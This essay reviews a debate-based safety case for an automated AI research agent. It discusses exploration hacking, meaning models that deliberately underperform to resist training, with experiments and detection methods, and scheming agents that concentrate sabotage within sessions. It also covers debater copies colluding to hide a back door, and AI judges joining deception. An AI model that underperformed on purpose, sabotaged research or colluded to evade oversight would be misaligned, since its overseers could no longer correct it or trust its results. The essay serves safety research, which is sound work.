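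Buhl and colleagues use the example of an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Researchers send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours on something that would take people one or two weeks. It then sends back a paper, and staff reset the data centre. The main danger Buhl and colleagues examine is sabotage, such as faked data or false results.

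The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the AI gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps this error rate low while the AI is in use.
4. At that error rate, the AI can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

### From good debating to right answers

The developer can't measure the error rate by marking the AI's answers, because debate is meant for questions whose answers people can't mark. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge decide the end of every branch. This procedure would take far too long to run, but they hope that a debate between two good debaters, which follows a single branch, will reach the same verdict.

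Obfuscated arguments would break this link, because the full procedure would find a flaw that the debaters would miss. Most known fixes require stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues think that instability would make the system less useful but not less safe, since prover-estimator debate should return no answer when an argument is unstable.

The full procedure could also reach a wrong answer. Suppose an AI defends the new billing system with two subclaims, that every refund passed its test and that any refund that passes its test is correct. In the first, passing means the program didn't crash, and in the second it means the amount matched the warehouse slip. Both subclaims are true, but they don't show that every refund is correct. A judge who sees only one of them won't notice. Cross-examination can expose this trick by holding a debater to one definition, but prover-estimator debate doesn't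 include cross-examination.

The argument would also fail if the human input were bad, especially if many people made the same mistakes. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking people's verdicts against known answers in subjects such as mathematics, but people may make different mistakes on questions where nobody knows the answer.

### Exploration hacking

Training can also fail to find the best play, even in a well-designed game. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model tries. Suppose a critic knows about a back door in the billing code but mentions it in only one in a million attempts on average. Over 160,000 training attempts, there is about an 85% chance that the critic never mentions the back door and so is never rewarded for it.

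In exploration hacking, a model controls what training teaches it by deliberately not trying certain behaviour. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that do this. They taught a 14-billion-parameter model to write subtly faulty code whenever a task included a software tool that safety testers often use. The model passed about 65% of tests on tasks without the tool and about 20% on tasks with it. When they then rewarded it for passing tests, its score on tasks with the tool stayed roughly flat, while it continued to do well on the others. Models that they had only told to underperform largely recovered within 150 training steps.

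In another experiment, a model that followed a predictable rule resisted training better than one that varied its wrong answers. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt gets the same low score, none is above average and the model learns nothing from its reward. More finely graded rewards made resistance harder because attempts were less likely to tie. Rewarding debaters by their share of the judge's votes may therefore offer some protection, though Jang and colleagues didn't test debates.

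The models' deliberate underperformance was fairly easy to detect and reverse. An AI monitor could distinguish these models from ones that were simply less capable. Small random changes to a model's weights also exposed the sabotage by temporarily improving its performance on the affected tasks. About 100 steps of training on good solutions restored its coding ability. But these models wrote out their plans to underperform in their private reasoning, and a more capable model might not. A developer using debate may also have no good examples to train on, since the AI is supposed to produce arguments that people couldn't write.

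Current models seem able to plan exploration hacking but not very likely to carry it out. Jang and colleagues left files about the training process where 12 leading models could find them. An AI judge classified 18–23% of the responses as exploration hacking, depending on how much the files revealed. Many other responses included reasoning about the training but no deliberate underperformance. OpenAI has also reported that a model reasoned elaborately about tests and rewards in some scenarios by the end of training meant to improve its capabilities. Exploration hacking would require similar reasoning, though such reasoning alone isn't exploration hacking.

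Buhl and colleagues therefore want an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial rewards. This would spare developers from having to define or detect scheming. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that Alice wasn't holding back. But the result would be the same if Bob were also holding back. Another idea is to sample many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward a given amount of searching should find.

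Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to reliably guarantee that a critic has missed no winning argument. A complete guarantee may be almost as hard to get as a solution to the original problem, because a developer would need to account for arguments that no person has thought of.

### Why the argument covers only low stakes

Even a well-trained AI will make some mistakes, so Buhl and colleagues confine their argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let *ρ* be the most harm one bad decision can do and *k* the number of decisions the AI makes between rounds of training. A new kind of mistake can then do up to *ρk* of harm before training can correct it. For example, if a wrong invoice costs at most £100 and developers retrain the billing agent after every 50 invoices, a new kind of billing mistake can cost at most £5,000 before retraining. The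 company can repay its customers and carry on. But if the agent can leak every customer's records in one step, retraining it afterwards won't undo the harm.

With a perfect training signal, the total loss over *T* decisions grows no faster than in proportion to

*ρk*√*T*,

so the average loss per decision shrinks over time. Debate won't provide a perfect signal. If it leaves the AI wrong in a fraction *ε* of cases, there is a further loss of up to about *ρεT*, which doesn't shrink per decision. With a 1% error rate and errors that cost £100, this comes to £1 per invoice for as long as the agent is in use.

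Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that each remaining error does as much harm as possible, and argue that useful sabotage would take several bad actions in one session. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per session, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes ten. If the bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in a session is about one in nine million. But a scheming agent could concentrate its bad actions in certain sessions. Over 1,000 sessions, the same error rate allows 1,000 bad actions, which is enough to sabotage 100 sessions. So besides a low average error rate, the developer needs evidence that the agent can't concentrate its errors where they do the most harm. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate between sessions, but doesn't prevent it from concentrating errors within one.

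In high-stakes settings, where a single error could be disastrous, the third and fourth claims both fail. Buhl and colleagues suggest running debates on possible actions before the agent takes any of them. They also hope that methods for exposing exploration hacking would reveal how a model might behave once deployed. They aren't confident that either will work. In an August 2026 discussion, transcribed by gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said that the larger problem of aligning AI far more capable than people was probably beyond current human institutions. Geoffrey Irving, who helped write both the original debate proposal and the safety case, signalled strong disagreement.

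*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases from a safety engineering perspective. It objects that they justify a system after its development, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly avoids this problem because it covers both training and use. But it addresses only sabotage, and leaves malicious code and the agent's escape to separate arguments.

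### Could the two debaters cooperate?

In debate, one AI's gain is the other's loss, which should discourage cooperation. But if the debaters are copies of one model, a copy that deliberately loses gives up only what the other copy gains. If both want to hide a back door, they can keep quiet about it without reducing their combined reward.

The reply is that training reinforces whatever wins in each role, regardless of the copies' goals, so a critic that mentions the back door and wins will become more likely to mention it again. This works as long as the critic sometimes mentions the back door, which is why the safety case needs an exploration guarantee. Kenton and colleagues propose starting debate training before the AIs are misaligned enough to cooperate, so that they never learn to. That may be reasonable for a new model, but it doesn't help a developer who already suspects that a finished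 model is misaligned.

If the judge is an AI, it might also take part in the deception. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge model is capable of this, but they don't know whether a model good enough to judge would be incapable of it.

*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026), which is still in progress, tests whether debate helps detect sabotage in a benchmark of AI safety projects, some of which contain subtle sabotage. Debate gave little or no benefit over a single AI judge. Another method, in which many agents each investigate one specific kind of possible sabotage, raised the chance of rating a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one by about nine percentage points, but the researchers say this is within the noise. These results are about detection, so they don't show whether debate training would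 make an AI less likely to commit sabotage.

### Shared blind spots

Two copies of a model can miss the same flaw without cooperating. In the safety case, the agent's paper must pass several debates before anyone uses it, but extra debates won't help if neither copy can see the flaw.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three of the safety case's four authors, argues that AI systems could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none of them is scheming. One reason is that the systems' errors may be correlated. Suppose ten papers each find no sign that a new model is scheming, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being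 false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 20%.

Such connections can come from the AIs' training, from the biases of human reviewers, or from shared research methods. They can be hard to spot because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, a group of papers can be connected even when no two of them are. For example, if you toss a fair coin twice, the first result, the second result, and whether the two match are independent when taken two at a time, but any two of them determine the third.

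Debate doesn't yet deal with this well. It can reduce a large claim to a piece that a person can check, but someone still has to judge how far the pieces depend on each other. In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to estimate this, but he can't report a connection he doesn't see. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually reveal the mistake, but here a developer might release a dangerous AI first. Human reviewers may also miss the mistake, because AI-written research could depend on concepts that people can't follow.

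Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research will have these shared errors, but they don't measure them. Some evidence comes from the *SLMJury* study, where the best judges made mostly the same mistakes. Among other remedies, Bowkis and colleagues propose having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. Developers would score these studies by how well another AI could use them to predict the conclusions of the rest of the research.

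Some alignment research depends less on human judgement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used automated researchers to look for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. On public benchmarks, the best AI-generated methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. This is encouraging for problems that a benchmark can measure, but deciding whether a good score means that a model is safe still takes judgement.

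### Honest answers and safe actions

A model could debate honestly and still behave badly elsewhere. To guard against this, Buhl and colleagues would also use debate to judge the agent's actions, such as whether a step is the right one to take next. The results would go back into training, so the agent would face the same pressure during deployment as it did before. This would fail if the agent could interfere with its own training, or if staff stopped following the procedure.

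The safety case could also fail if each step looked fine but the steps together did harm. It defines honesty only as giving correct answers, but a paper can contain only correct statements and still mislead its readers. Buhl and colleagues say it is an open problem how far honest answers lead to safe actions.

Other questions have no simple facts for a judge to check. The safety case leaves out value judgements, but research involves many other kinds of judgement. For example, experts may disagree about how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. An AI, like the physicist who recognises an answer from similar problems, may also know things it can't justify step by step. Bowkis and colleagues think that dividing up such questions is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. They don't know how often this is true in alignment research.

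Kenton and colleagues want to try debate training on tasks without clear right answers, and suggest measuring the results with a more powerful AI judge. That would show whether debate brings a weak judge's verdicts closer to a strong judge's, but both could still be wrong.

### Do laboratories use debate?

A limited search found no first-hand report of a laboratory using debate to train or oversee a released model, which matches what Bodkin and colleagues found. Labs don't publish everything about their training, so one may have used debate without reporting it.

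The labs' own reports describe research on debate. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* explains that Anthropic's researchers were asking in 2023 whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for debate experiments. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 work at Google DeepMind was also an experiment. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that Google DeepMind's safety team now focuses more on "landing things in production", but that general remark isn't evidence that the team uses debate in production. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to supply more of the reward in future training, which would give labs a practical reason to adopt debate.
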